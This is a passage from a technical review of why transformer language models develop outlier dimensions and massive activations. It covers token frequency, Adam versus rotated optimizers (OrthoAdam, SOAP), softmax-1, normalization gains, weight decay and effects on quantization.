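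In models with 290 million parameters, Vemula averaged the size of each coordinate over all tokens and divided the largest average by the median. This ratio was 28.3 in a standard model and 7.0 in the protected stream. The top coordinate of the protected stream was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, and a stronger penalty on copying raised this factor to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations wherever it reads its answer from.

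The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The protected stream consists of copies of the scratch stream, passed through a map that starts as the identity, and both streams had the same top coordinate, number 22. The outlier may therefore have been copied from the scratch stream. That stream still fed ordinary attention layers, so every reason for outliers to form there remained.

The standard model is also a poor reference for massive activations, because its top coordinate was only 1.01 times as large at the first token as on average, which is the pattern of an outlier dimension. In the protected stream the outlier was four times weaker and concentrated on the first token, so the experiment seems to have changed the kind of outlier more than it rebuilt the original one. Vemula trained one seed per configuration and doesn't claim to know what function the outliers serve. *Understanding the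 Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds another candidate by linking them to resistance against inputs designed to cause errors.

### Frequent tokens

Punctuation marks attract attention, but they are also among the most common tokens in text. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT, the two whose normalization weights Kovaleva and colleagues had zeroed. The size of the activations at these coordinates rose with the token's frequency in the training text far more than at random coordinates. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the two coordinates, the attention heads no longer concentrated on separators and punctuation, and the model predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom.

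Coordinate 381 was most strongly linked to token frequency in the middle layers, where zeroing it also did the most damage. Coordinate 308 was linked to frequency in the early layers but mattered most in the last ones. Frequency therefore doesn't fully account for what the coordinates do.

To test for a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. In each model, they then zeroed the outlier coordinate whose removal did the most damage and measured accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

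| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About ten times fewer separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| A separator after every sentence, and many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Flattening the word frequencies nearly removed the damage, which supports the frequency explanation. Making the separator rarer increased the damage, whereas it should have reduced it if the separator's frequency were driving the outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one strong outlier depends on it more. They also concede that the third model was worse overall, which may partly explain its smaller damage. The table measures how much a model depends on a coordinate, not how large the activations there were.

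They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and attributed this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary, had two outlier coordinates. Zeroing both lowered its accuracy on a test with 100 image classes from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. So outlier dimensions don't always require skewed word frequencies.

Token frequency may still shape outliers in language models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that many recent models have last-layer coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs and raise the probability of common words. It also reports that the other coordinates outweigh them when a different word fits better. This seems to contradict the BERT result, where removing outliers made the model predict common words more often. The most likely explanation is that zeroing coordinates in every layer damages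 BERT so badly that it mostly predicts common words.

Token frequency is a poor explanation for massive activations, because in LLaMA2-13B they appear at the first token whether that token is common or rare.

### Large, and along an axis

These studies measured different things under similar names.

| Study | What it measured | Kind of outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Extreme values in layer outputs, mostly at punctuation | Close to massive activations |
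| Sun and colleagues | Single values in the residual stream | Massive activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Length of the first token's vector | Massive activations, without regard to coordinates |
| Vemula | Average size of each coordinate, and its concentration on the first token | Outlier dimension in the standard model, mixed in the protected stream |
| Puccetti and colleagues | Extreme normalization weights and the damage from zeroing them | Outlier dimensions |
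| *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* | Last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs | Outlier dimensions |

The attention accounts mostly concern massive activations. The Adam experiments of Elhage and colleagues and of Caples and Neuhaus instead measured kurtosis within a token's vector, which rises with either massive activations or outlier dimensions. The two occupy different coordinates in LLaMA2, so a good explanation of one may not apply to the other.

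Attention explains several facts that Adam alone does not. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so rescaling the weights does not explain why massive activations tend to appear at the first token. Adam also does not explain why their values are nearly constant across texts, or why a learned constant, a gate or a change to the gradients shrinks them. Chen and colleagues trained every model with AdamW and still saw massive activations shrink.

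However, none of these functions requires an outlier to lie along a coordinate axis. Heads read the stream through full matrices, which can pick out any direction equally well, and the damping of gradients depends on a token's RMS, which rotation doesn't change. Only the largest gain in the inequality refers to individual coordinates, and in a model with a single gain, that term doesn't either. A frequent word could also be marked by a vector at any angle. These functions can explain why some direction becomes large, but not why it lies along an axis. Adam's separate treatment of each weight might explain that.

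A random rotation lowers a token's kurtosis to about 3 but doesn't change its vector's length, so length is the better measure for deciding whether Adam affects size as well as alignment. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) compares lengths under Adam and SGD. Under Adam, some tokens had residual-stream vectors much longer than the rest. Switching to SGD removed these peaks in length but not the attention sinks, and replacing softmax with ReLU-based attention also removed the peaks. The symmetry argument can't explain the effect of SGD, because rotation preserves length. Adam apparently helps to make the vectors long, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out a role for the optimizer. The result also counts against gradient pressure as a sufficient cause, since many tokens still attended to the sink under SGD, and their gradients should still have accumulated there.

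## Whether changing the optimizer alone removes outliers

If outliers line up with the coordinates because Adam rescales each weight separately, then running Adam in other axes should remove them, even if nothing else in the training recipe changes. Two groups have tried this on language models with more than 100 million parameters. Kaul and colleagues ran Adam in fixed random axes, while He and colleagues used optimizers that derive their axes from the gradients. Outliers shrank dramatically in both cases. However, Kaul and colleagues also made two changes to the architecture, and undoing either one brought the outliers back.

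### Adam in random axes

OrthoAdam, the optimizer that Kaul and colleagues built, draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each group of weights before training and then keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient, updates Adam's two running averages in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back:

$$\bar g_t = Q\,g_t, \qquad \bar m_t = \beta_1 \bar m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g_t, \qquad \bar v_t = \beta_2 \bar v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t^2$$

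$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,Q^\top\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the rotated averages after the usual correction for starting at zero. The weights stay in their ordinary axes, so the trained model needs no extra rotations.

A random rotation $Q$ makes the entries of any high-dimensional gradient roughly Gaussian. Adam's first step keeps only their signs, so the angle between the step and the gradient is always about 37 degrees, whatever the gradient's direction. With ordinary Adam, the angle ranges from 0 to almost 90 degrees.

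For a weight matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a $Q$ that mixed all the entries would have more than five trillion entries, so in practice the rotation has to act on the rows or the columns. The reported overhead fits this. Memory use rose from 61.9 to 65.0 gigabytes for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and training slowed from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second for a model with 130 million.

Training with OrthoAdam is nearly the same experiment as the independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues. If we store $\tilde\theta = Q\theta$, build $Q^\top$ into the network and train $\tilde\theta$ with ordinary Adam, then $\theta$ changes by exactly the amounts that OrthoAdam would give. Kaul and colleagues considered building the rotations into the network but put them in the optimizer instead. The two experiments should give the same results unless the models or the measurements differ.

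### Five optimizers on one model

Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion tokens of web text. They had already changed the model in three ways. They removed the biases from its linear layers, used RMSNorm with a single gain, and replaced softmax with a function they call softmax-1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

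The added 1 acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and an empty value vector. A head with nothing to contribute can now give all real tokens low scores. If 1,000 tokens each have a score of −11.5, together they receive about 1 percent of the weight, and none of them needs a much higher score than the others. In two models that differed only in this function, the first token's share of all attention fell from 46 to 4 percent with the added 1, and both models learned equally well.

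The table shows the results with all three changes in place.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam because it trained for eight times as many steps, so undertraining doesn't explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam reached nearly the same perplexity as Adam in the same number of steps, and its kurtosis was that of a Gaussian.

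The table supports the view that Adam's running average of squared gradients matters more than its momentum. RMSProp, which keeps only that average, had a kurtosis of 70, while SGD with momentum had a kurtosis of 5. Momentum seems to strengthen outliers when combined with this average, since Adam's kurtosis was twice that of RMSProp.

### Putting the architecture back

Three runs in the same ablation keep OrthoAdam but undo one architectural change each, and kurtosis is high again in all three. Kaul and colleagues note that the outliers return with either of the other normalization layers, but for ordinary softmax they mention only that attention concentrates on the first token again. The table compares the kurtosis of these runs with that of the Adam runs, and a dash means the ablation has no such run.

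| Attention and normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1, RMSNorm with a single gain | 140 | 3.0 |
| Softmax-1, RMSNorm with a gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| Softmax-1, LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |
| Ordinary softmax, RMSNorm with a single gain | – | 323 |
| Ordinary softmax, LayerNorm | 264 | – |

With a separate gain for each coordinate, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis by a quarter in one case and raised it by two thirds in the other. The table gives one number per configuration, so either change could be due to chance, but neither case came close to the 47-fold reduction in the top row.

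The symmetry argument predicts that changing the optimizer alone won't fully remove outliers, because per-coordinate gains depend on the axes under any optimizer. It doesn't predict the size of the effect, and the return of kurtosis to several hundred is surprising. Elhage and colleagues found that kurtosis hardly changed when they removed the separate gains from a model trained with Adam. Their experiment could not have shown that the gains alone are enough to produce outliers, because Adam was still producing them.

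Changing only the optimizer, by running Adam along random axes, does not remove outlier dimensions from a GPT-2 that keeps its original normalization layers.

### The first token and the others

Softmax has no connection to the axes of the residual stream, so the return of the outliers with ordinary softmax needs a separate explanation. Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately in longer training runs, and their results help to find one. Each cell gives the kurtosis at the first token, then at all other tokens.

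| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, 60 million parameters | GPT-2, 130 million | Llama 2 architecture, 130 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 314 / 78 | 515 / 142 | 435 / 170 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 106 / 81 | 175 / 144 | 208 / 181 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 261 / 11 | 446 / 20 | 436 / 170 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 10 / 7.3 | 4.2 / 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam act on different outliers. Softmax-1 lowers the first token's kurtosis to roughly the level of the other tokens and leaves theirs unchanged, so an outlier dimension remains that is large at every position. OrthoAdam reduces kurtosis about sevenfold at the later tokens but by less than a fifth at the first, where a massive activation remains. These results are the clearest experimental separation of outlier dimensions from massive activations. The value of 323 in the ablation probably comes mostly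 from the first token.

Changing the softmax cut kurtosis at the first token by two thirds even with Adam, so attention affects the outliers there. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate remedies, but this holds only for outliers at later tokens.

With the Llama 2 architecture, however, OrthoAdam alone did not reduce outliers, so the claim in the Kaul and colleagues preprint that each method significantly reduces them is wrong for this run. But the results are suspiciously close to those of the Adam run. The largest activation at later tokens averaged 1,629 with OrthoAdam and 1,627 with Adam, and the correlation between kurtosis and another measure of outliers at the first token was 0.931 in both runs. Models trained with different optimizers, or with different random seeds, would normally differ more than this. Perhaps the rotation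 was switched off in that run, or someone entered the wrong run in the table. The run labels are the same in both versions of the paper, so they don't settle the question. Until someone repeats the experiment, the Llama 2 row is poor evidence for or against the optimizer explanation.

### Something else favours the axes

OrthoAdam's result with ordinary softmax is harder to reconcile with the symmetry argument. The model in that run had a single gain per normalization layer and no biases. If we rotate its residual stream by $R$ and replace each $Q$ that acts on the stream by $QR^\top$, training runs exactly as before, only rotated. Since $QR^\top$ is as likely to be drawn as $Q$, every rotated version of the trained model is equally likely. Massive activations could still form at the first token, but they should point in random directions and have a kurtosis of about 3, whereas the measured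 kurtosis was 323.

Some other part of the model or the training must therefore favour the coordinate axes. Softmax can't favour them, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the attention scores. Most likely, ordinary softmax encourages a large vector at the first token, and a preference for the axes that is too weak to matter elsewhere then pulls this vector onto one of them.

Several things could explain that preference. OrthoAdam may have left some weights that act on the residual stream unrotated. Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, would also single out the axes. So would rounding, if the models were trained in 16-bit arithmetic. In the longer training run, the largest coordinate at the first token averaged 4,285, and 16-bit numbers of that size are 4 apart. Elhage and colleagues found no sign that rounding mattered, but it would be much coarser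 for values this large.

Training using SGD with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5.0, whereas a randomly oriented vector of width 768 typically has a kurtosis within about 0.2 of 3. SGD with momentum has no preferred axes that could explain the difference. The effect is tiny compared with Adam's, but it suggests that something in these models besides the optimizer depends on the axes.

Using OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together shortens the first token's vector as well as turning it away from the axes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the vector's largest coordinate averaged 56,798 across layers with Adam and softmax, so its average length was at least that. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the largest coordinate averaged 182. The model is 2,048 coordinates wide, so the average length was at most $182 \times \sqrt{2{,}048} \approx 8{,}200$, less than a sixth of its length with Adam and softmax. Kaul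 and colleagues ran this model only with both changes or neither, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible.

### Quantization after the combined treatment

The quantization results have the same limitation, because they also compare models with both changes to models with neither. In their harshest 8-bit scheme, Kaul and colleagues used one scale factor for each whole weight matrix and each layer's inputs and outputs. The perplexity of the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 13.4 to 45.1 with the standard recipe, but only from 13.3 to 13.5 with the combined treatment. When they quantized only the weights, to 4 bits, perplexity was 3,578 with the standard recipe and 13.6 with the combined treatment.

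The weights matter because the largest ones are at the same coordinates as the outlier activations, particularly in the matrices that write to the residual stream. But high activation kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a model will collapse when its weights are quantized. The small Llama 2 model had a kurtosis of 435 at the first token, and storing its weights in 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 17.4 to 21.5. The treated version ended slightly lower, at 19.7.

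### Axes chosen from the gradients

He et al. tested rotation differently, using SOAP, which runs Adam in the eigenvector axes of Shampoo's two matrices. They also ran Adafactor in those axes, which makes it behave much like Shampoo. Adafactor saves memory by approximating Adam's table of squared gradients with one factor per row and one per column.

The models had 130 million parameters, were trained on computer code, and used pre-normalization with an RMSNorm that had no learned weights. At several batch sizes, AdamW and Adafactor run in the ordinary axes produced high kurtosis, while their rotated versions kept it low. The rotated versions also reduced the loss more per step, although each step takes more computation.

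These models had no gains, so the result is consistent with OrthoAdam's success in a model with a single gain. A second set of runs used an ordinary LayerNorm in a 125-million-parameter model with the OPT architecture, trained on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. The table compares this model's kurtosis with the values for Bondarenko and colleagues' gated attention and for the Outlier Protected block, which does not normalize the stream. All values use He and colleagues' scale, where 1 means no outliers.

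| Optimizer | LayerNorm | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, maximum learning rate 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| The same with $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

SOAP alone reduced the standard model's kurtosis by a factor of 12 and made 8-bit arithmetic workable. Converting the weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 14.8 to 16.4 with SOAP, and from 15.4 to 59.0 with AdamW at the same learning rate.

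The first and last columns are good evidence that the optimizer and normalization cause outliers jointly, although the Outlier Protected block also changes the attention scores and scales down the layer outputs. The standard model's excess above the minimum of 1 is about 60. It falls to about 4 when only the optimizer changes and to 11 when only the block changes. If the two causes simply added up, the excess with both present would be about 15, so roughly three quarters of it appears only when a diagonal optimizer and a normalized stream occur together.

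The middle column fits less well. Gating reduced outliers under AdamW, but under SOAP the gated model had three times the kurtosis of the standard one. Its kurtosis was also no lower than under AdamW with a larger $\epsilon$, so SOAP doesn't reliably bring kurtosis close to its minimum either. He and colleagues don't explain the gated model's result.

The row with a larger $\epsilon$ tests Adam's adaptivity without rotation. For a weight whose $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's step is approximately $(\eta/\epsilon)\,\hat m_t$, which is SGD with momentum. Raising $\epsilon$ moves Adam gradually towards SGD, starting with the weights that have the smallest gradients. In the models trained on code, kurtosis fell steadily as He and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$, and the loss hardly changed below $3\times10^{-4}$.

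The same change as in the table reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10 in their standard 7-billion-parameter model, with normalization left in place. This is the largest model in which either group removed most of the outliers by changing only the optimizer, but it learned much more slowly. The change had less effect in the small OPT model, where perplexity after conversion to 8 bits rose from 59 to 216.

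### Why SOAP and OrthoAdam seem to disagree

Under LayerNorm, He and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 5.1 with SOAP, and Kaul and colleagues measured 188 with OrthoAdam, but they used different formulas. He and colleagues average each coordinate over all tokens before comparing coordinates, whereas Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis separately at each token.

He and colleagues' measure averages over tokens, which can hide a spike at a single token. In a model with 768 coordinates and activations of ±1, a spike of 100 at the first of 512 tokens gives a kurtosis of about 660 at that token, but only 1.5 by their measure. A model trained with SOAP could therefore have moderate massive activations despite its low score.

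This could reconcile SOAP's result with OrthoAdam's failure under ordinary softmax, where the remaining outliers were mostly at the first token. It would also explain why Elhage and colleagues measured a kurtosis of about 3 in their independent-rotations model, if they averaged over many positions.

This explanation is weaker for the LayerNorm result. That OrthoAdam run used softmax-1, which removes most of what is special about the first token, so the 188 is harder to attribute to a single position. A single position could still be responsible, because the ablation doesn't separate positions.

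SOAP also chooses its axes differently from OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam's random rotation mixes all gradient directions, which makes the divisors nearly equal, as Maes and colleagues found. OrthoAdam then resembles SGD with momentum and an automatically adjusted learning rate. SOAP recomputed its axes every 10 steps and gave the directions with consistently large gradients a larger divisor, which shrinks their updates. One might expect this to keep a large shared component from growing.

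He and colleagues' similarity measurements count against that idea, since tokens were even more alike under the rotated optimizers than under Adam. Kurtosis is the gap between this similarity and the correlations between different coordinates. Under the rotated optimizers, the correlations rose almost exactly as much as the similarity, so the gap stayed small, whereas it widened under Adam and Adafactor.

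Neither kind of rotation should remove the influence of LayerNorm's gains. These gains may partly explain why SOAP leaves a kurtosis of 5.1, compared with 1.2 in the Outlier Protected block. It is unclear why OrthoAdam leaves so much more kurtosis. The models also differed in training text, activation function and length of training. Applying both optimizers to one model and measuring every token position separately would resolve most of this uncertainty.

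### The missing SGD run

SGD is the cleanest test of whether Adam is necessary, because it has no preferred axes and requires no choice of rotation. But both SGD runs by Kaul and colleagues used softmax-1 and a single gain. OrthoAdam failed without those two changes, so these runs can't show whether SGD would fail without them too. Neither group trained an unmodified transformer of this size with SGD.

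Limited compute was probably not the reason for leaving out an SGD run with LayerNorm and ordinary softmax. It would have needed about as much compute as the other SGD runs, which took 320,000 steps, as many as the main runs with 130 million parameters. Such a model might train less stably, but the runs with modified versions can't show whether it would. He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SGD and Adam on an image classifier without attention, where both optimizers learned equally fast and Adam produced more outliers.

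That comparison is fair, but outliers appeared in the residual stream only after He and colleagues whitened the images, which gives the input coordinates equal variance and removes the correlations between them. They suggest that a transformer's randomly initialized embeddings have a similar effect. The classifier also can't be used to test the role of softmax.

If the missing run used a single gain and ordinary softmax, the symmetry argument implies that SGD should give a kurtosis near 3 at every token. A high value at the first token would confirm that something besides the optimizer favours the axes. With LayerNorm or per-coordinate RMSNorm, the argument doesn't determine the outcome, because SGD also trains a separate gain for each coordinate. If the kurtosis then reached the hundreds, Adam would not be necessary for outliers, and the gains could produce them. The 12-million-parameter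 model trained on children's stories had no outliers under SGD, which makes a low kurtosis more likely, but OrthoAdam's failures occurred in models more than ten times as large.

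## How Adam makes a few coordinates grow

The broken symmetry does not explain how training makes a handful of coordinates hundreds of times larger than the rest. To find out, He et al. changed Adam's settings and tracked the growth of kurtosis step by step. McClendon et al. instead followed the weights that produce individual large coordinates.

### Learning rate and adaptivity

Smaller learning rates lead to smaller outliers. When He and colleagues lowered the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in models with 130 million parameters, kurtosis fell with every normalization layer they tried and in the Outlier Protected block, while the models learned about as fast as before. They got the same result at 1.2 billion parameters when they lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0006.

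Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, which also reduced kurtosis, slowed learning considerably in the 7-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller ones. Model size may explain the difference. If the whole gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about $9\times10^{-5}$ in a model with 130 million parameters and $1.2\times10^{-5}$ in one with 7 billion. Adding $10^{-5}$ to the divisor shortens a typical step by a tenth in the smaller model and by almost half in the larger one. The same $\epsilon$ therefore removes much more of Adam's adaptivity in larger models, and with it some of Adam's speed.

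### Splitting the growth of kurtosis

To see how individual updates change kurtosis, He and colleagues wrote it as $m_4/m_2^2$, where $m_2$ is the average squared size of the coordinates and $m_4$ the average fourth power. For a single token with coordinates $x_j$, a training step that changes each coordinate by $\delta_j$ changes $m_4$ by

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_j\left(4x_j^3\delta_j + 6x_j^2\delta_j^2 + 4x_j\delta_j^3 + \delta_j^4\right)$$

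The version for many tokens has the same structure. Each $\delta_j$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, so the four terms scale with $\eta$, $\eta^2$, $\eta^3$ and $\eta^4$. The linear term can raise or lower $m_4$, but the quadratic term can only raise it.

He and colleagues added up these terms over training for the input to the second block of their 130-million-parameter models. In the standard pre-norm model, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in $m_4$, and the cubic and quartic terms were negligible. Lowering the learning rate, raising $\epsilon$ and switching to SOAP each made the quadratic term smaller. They regard this as one mechanism behind all their findings about optimizers and architectures.

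The quadratic sum can grow even if a coordinate ends where it started. Suppose a coordinate moves from 10 to 11 and back to 10. Its square goes from 100 to 121 to 100. The quadratic terms contribute 1 at each step, 2 in total, and the linear terms contribute 20 and then −22. In the Outlier Protected block, the quadratic term was also large, but the linear term similarly cancelled much of it. The block's $m_2$ also rose strongly, so its kurtosis increased only a little.

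He and colleagues had also switched off momentum for this analysis, and when they switched it back on, the linear term dominated. Outliers could still grow in the same way with momentum. If successive gradients were pure noise, momentum with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ would spread each gradient over many steps and reduce the variance of a single step to about 5 percent of its value without momentum. A coordinate would still wander just as far over thousands of steps, but about 95 percent of the growth in its square would now appear in the linear term, because neighbouring steps would tend to point the same way. The analysis is therefore consistent with large, noisy steps driving the growth, but it doesn't establish that they do. It also doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so much more than the others, since $m_4$ would also rise if all of them grew together.

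### Weight decay, dropout and number formats

Training choices other than Adam's own settings also matter. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained GPT-style models with 6 billion parameters from scratch, always with AdamW and the same architecture. They changed one training choice at a time and measured how much accuracy the models lost on eight tasks after conversion to 8 bits.

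With a weight decay of 0.001 the accuracy loss was 1.36 percent, and with 0.1 it was 0.09 percent. Gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient when its length exceeds a limit, also reduced the loss, while more dropout increased it. Models trained in fp16 lost more accuracy than models trained in bf16, and in one layer that Ahmadian and colleagues examined, the rounding error of the activations after conversion was 6.9 times as large. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision, so it rounds ordinary numbers more coarsely. If coarse rounding during training caused outliers, bf16 should have done worse. Ahmadian and colleagues suspect that very small numbers turn into zero in fp16.

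A 52-billion-parameter model trained with the best settings lost less than 0.3 percent of its accuracy when converted to 8-bit. OPT-66B, a model of similar size from Meta, lost about 42 percent on three of the tasks. Training a large model with AdamW therefore doesn't by itself guarantee outliers large enough to make the model hard to quantize.

This evidence is about quantization and only indirectly about outliers. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants had an outlier dimension by Dettmers and colleagues' definition, and looser definitions didn't clearly track the loss of accuracy either. The dropout result also conflicts with what He and colleagues found in their small OPT model, where removing dropout raised kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7. Weight decay is the most useful lead, because later work on individual coordinates also points to it.

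### How massive activations rise during training

Much of the work on individual coordinates concerns massive activations at attention sinks, not outlier dimensions that are large at every token. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) traced massive activations through the training of the Pythia models, nine open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 published intermediate versions each. For each layer, the researchers divided the largest activation by the median and averaged this ratio over ten texts.

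The ratio was small in the untrained models. In the middle layers it climbed steadily until training ended, while in many early and late layers it peaked and then declined. At the end of training the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. One formula fitted both shapes in all 188 layers:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x_t}\log x_t + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

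The logarithm produces the climb and the exponential produces the decline. The formula explained 98.4 percent of the variance on average, but each layer has its own five constants and the curves are smooth, with a few dozen points each, which makes a close fit easier to get. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues could also predict the final level $K$ fairly well from a layer's position and the model's dimensions, but they could hardly predict the constant that mainly sets the timing of the peak. They tested only one family of models and don't offer a mechanism for the curve.

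### The force on the weights behind a coordinate

McClendon and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, looked for that mechanism in the weights. A layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part, and each has one row of weights per coordinate. Let $w$ be all the rows that write to a given coordinate, joined into one long vector. AdamW updates them by

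$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. Squaring the length and dropping the tiny terms in $\eta^2$ gives

$$\|w\|^2 \leftarrow \|w\|^2\left(1 + 2\eta\,(\tilde G - \lambda)\right), \qquad \tilde G = \frac{-\langle w, \tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}$$

McClendon and colleagues call $\tilde G$ the maintaining force. It measures how strongly the updates push the weights further in the direction they already point, relative to the weights' size. The weights grow when $\tilde G$ exceeds $\lambda$ and shrink when it is smaller. The same formula with the ordinary gradient $g$ gives the raw force.

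They measured both forces in Pythia-410M at three points between steps 16,000 and 48,000. The raw force on the large coordinates was about 0.0001, a hundredth of Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01, so decay would have shrunk these weights if only the raw gradient had opposed it. After Adam's rescaling, the force on the group of large coordinates was above 0.01, while the force on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero.

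Suppose a weight of 0.1 has a gradient that fluctuates with a typical size of 0.002 but pushes the weight outward by 0.00001 on average. The raw force, which is the average push divided by the weight, is $0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001$. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, 0.002, so the average push becomes 0.005 and the force becomes $0.005/0.1 = 0.05$, five times the decay coefficient of 0.01. Adam can therefore sustain a weight that has a small but persistent push, while SGD with the same decay would let it fade.

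This makes Adam's role in the size of massive activations more concrete, but McClendon and colleagues estimated Adam's divisors from 200 short passages of Wikipedia text instead of reading them from the optimizer's state during training. The weights they measured had also grown under Adam. Weights trained with SGD would have a different size and gradient, so we can't infer from the raw force in this model where they would have settled. The rescaling doesn't explain the alignment with coordinate axes, because Adam run in random axes also enlarges small, persistent gradients.

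### Why the growth stops

The growth condition also implies where a coordinate should peak, namely where $\tilde G = \lambda$. McClendon and colleagues assume that the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$ and that the push on the weights, $\|w\|\tilde G$, changes as some power of that size, $c\,m^q$. At the peak the push equals the pull of the decay, $\lambda\|w\|$, which gives

$$c\,m^q \propto \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

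When a model with 51 million parameters was trained with decay coefficients $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the activation's peak size fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times the decay halved the peak. This implies $q = -1$, meaning that the push is inversely proportional to the activation's size. The peak also came earlier with stronger decay, and without decay the activation did not peak during the run.

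The exponent is fitted to these runs, so they can't confirm it as a prediction. The model separately predicts how $\|w\|$ rises. If the push is proportional to $1/\|w\|$ and decay is still weak, $\|w\|^2$ grows by a constant amount per step, so $\|w\|$ grows as the square root of time. The measured weights grew this way before the peak.

Pure noise would produce both patterns too. If Adam's steps pointed in random directions with a typical length of $\eta s$, each would add $\eta^2 s^2$ to $\|w\|^2$, which is the term that the derivation drops. The length would again grow as the square root of time, and decay would halt it at

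$$\|w\| = s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

which also scales as $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the force on the large coordinates in Pythia-410M was systematically outward and the force on random ones wasn't. But the exponent doesn't distinguish a push that weakens with size from ordinary wandering, and the importance of the quadratic term in the analysis by He and colleagues is a reason to take the wandering seriously.

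The model doesn't cover the decline after the peak. In the run with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the activation shrank by about a fifth even though the length of the weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues don't know why, but they did show that weight decay affects the overall scale. They continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay, at a constant learning rate. The median coordinate kept rising without decay and fell by 11 percent with it. The massive activation levelled off with decay but didn't clearly fall.

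Another experiment suggests that weight decay isn't the only thing limiting the largest activations. When McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights behind the largest coordinate during the declining phase, training pulled the activation back with or without weight decay. They then increased the sink token's root-mean-square size by the same amount in two ways, through the largest coordinate alone and through the top 16. Within 300 steps, training removed 73 percent of the excess in the first case and 71 percent in the second. Training seems to correct the size of the whole token, which fits the idea that massive activations damp the gradients accumulating there.

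### Which coordinates win

As the symmetry argument implies, which coordinates become large depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues trained their 51-million-parameter model twice with the same data and architecture but different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 207, 399 and 308 in one run and 263, 114 and 399 in the other. Three versions of Pythia-410M with different seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three.

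The top coordinates are determined early in training. In the main Pythia-410M run, the final top three were already the top three at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, the top coordinate was first 221, then 308, and then 207, which remained so from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

The forum study of a GPT-2-scale model shows how a small head start can grow. In that model, coordinate 275 came to track uncertainty about the next token. The word "the" started with an extreme value in this coordinate, which alone shifted the coordinate's average over all tokens by about −0.125, more than half of the total shift of −0.22. Nothing else in the model had moved yet, because the final prediction matrix and all the matrices that write to the stream started at zero.

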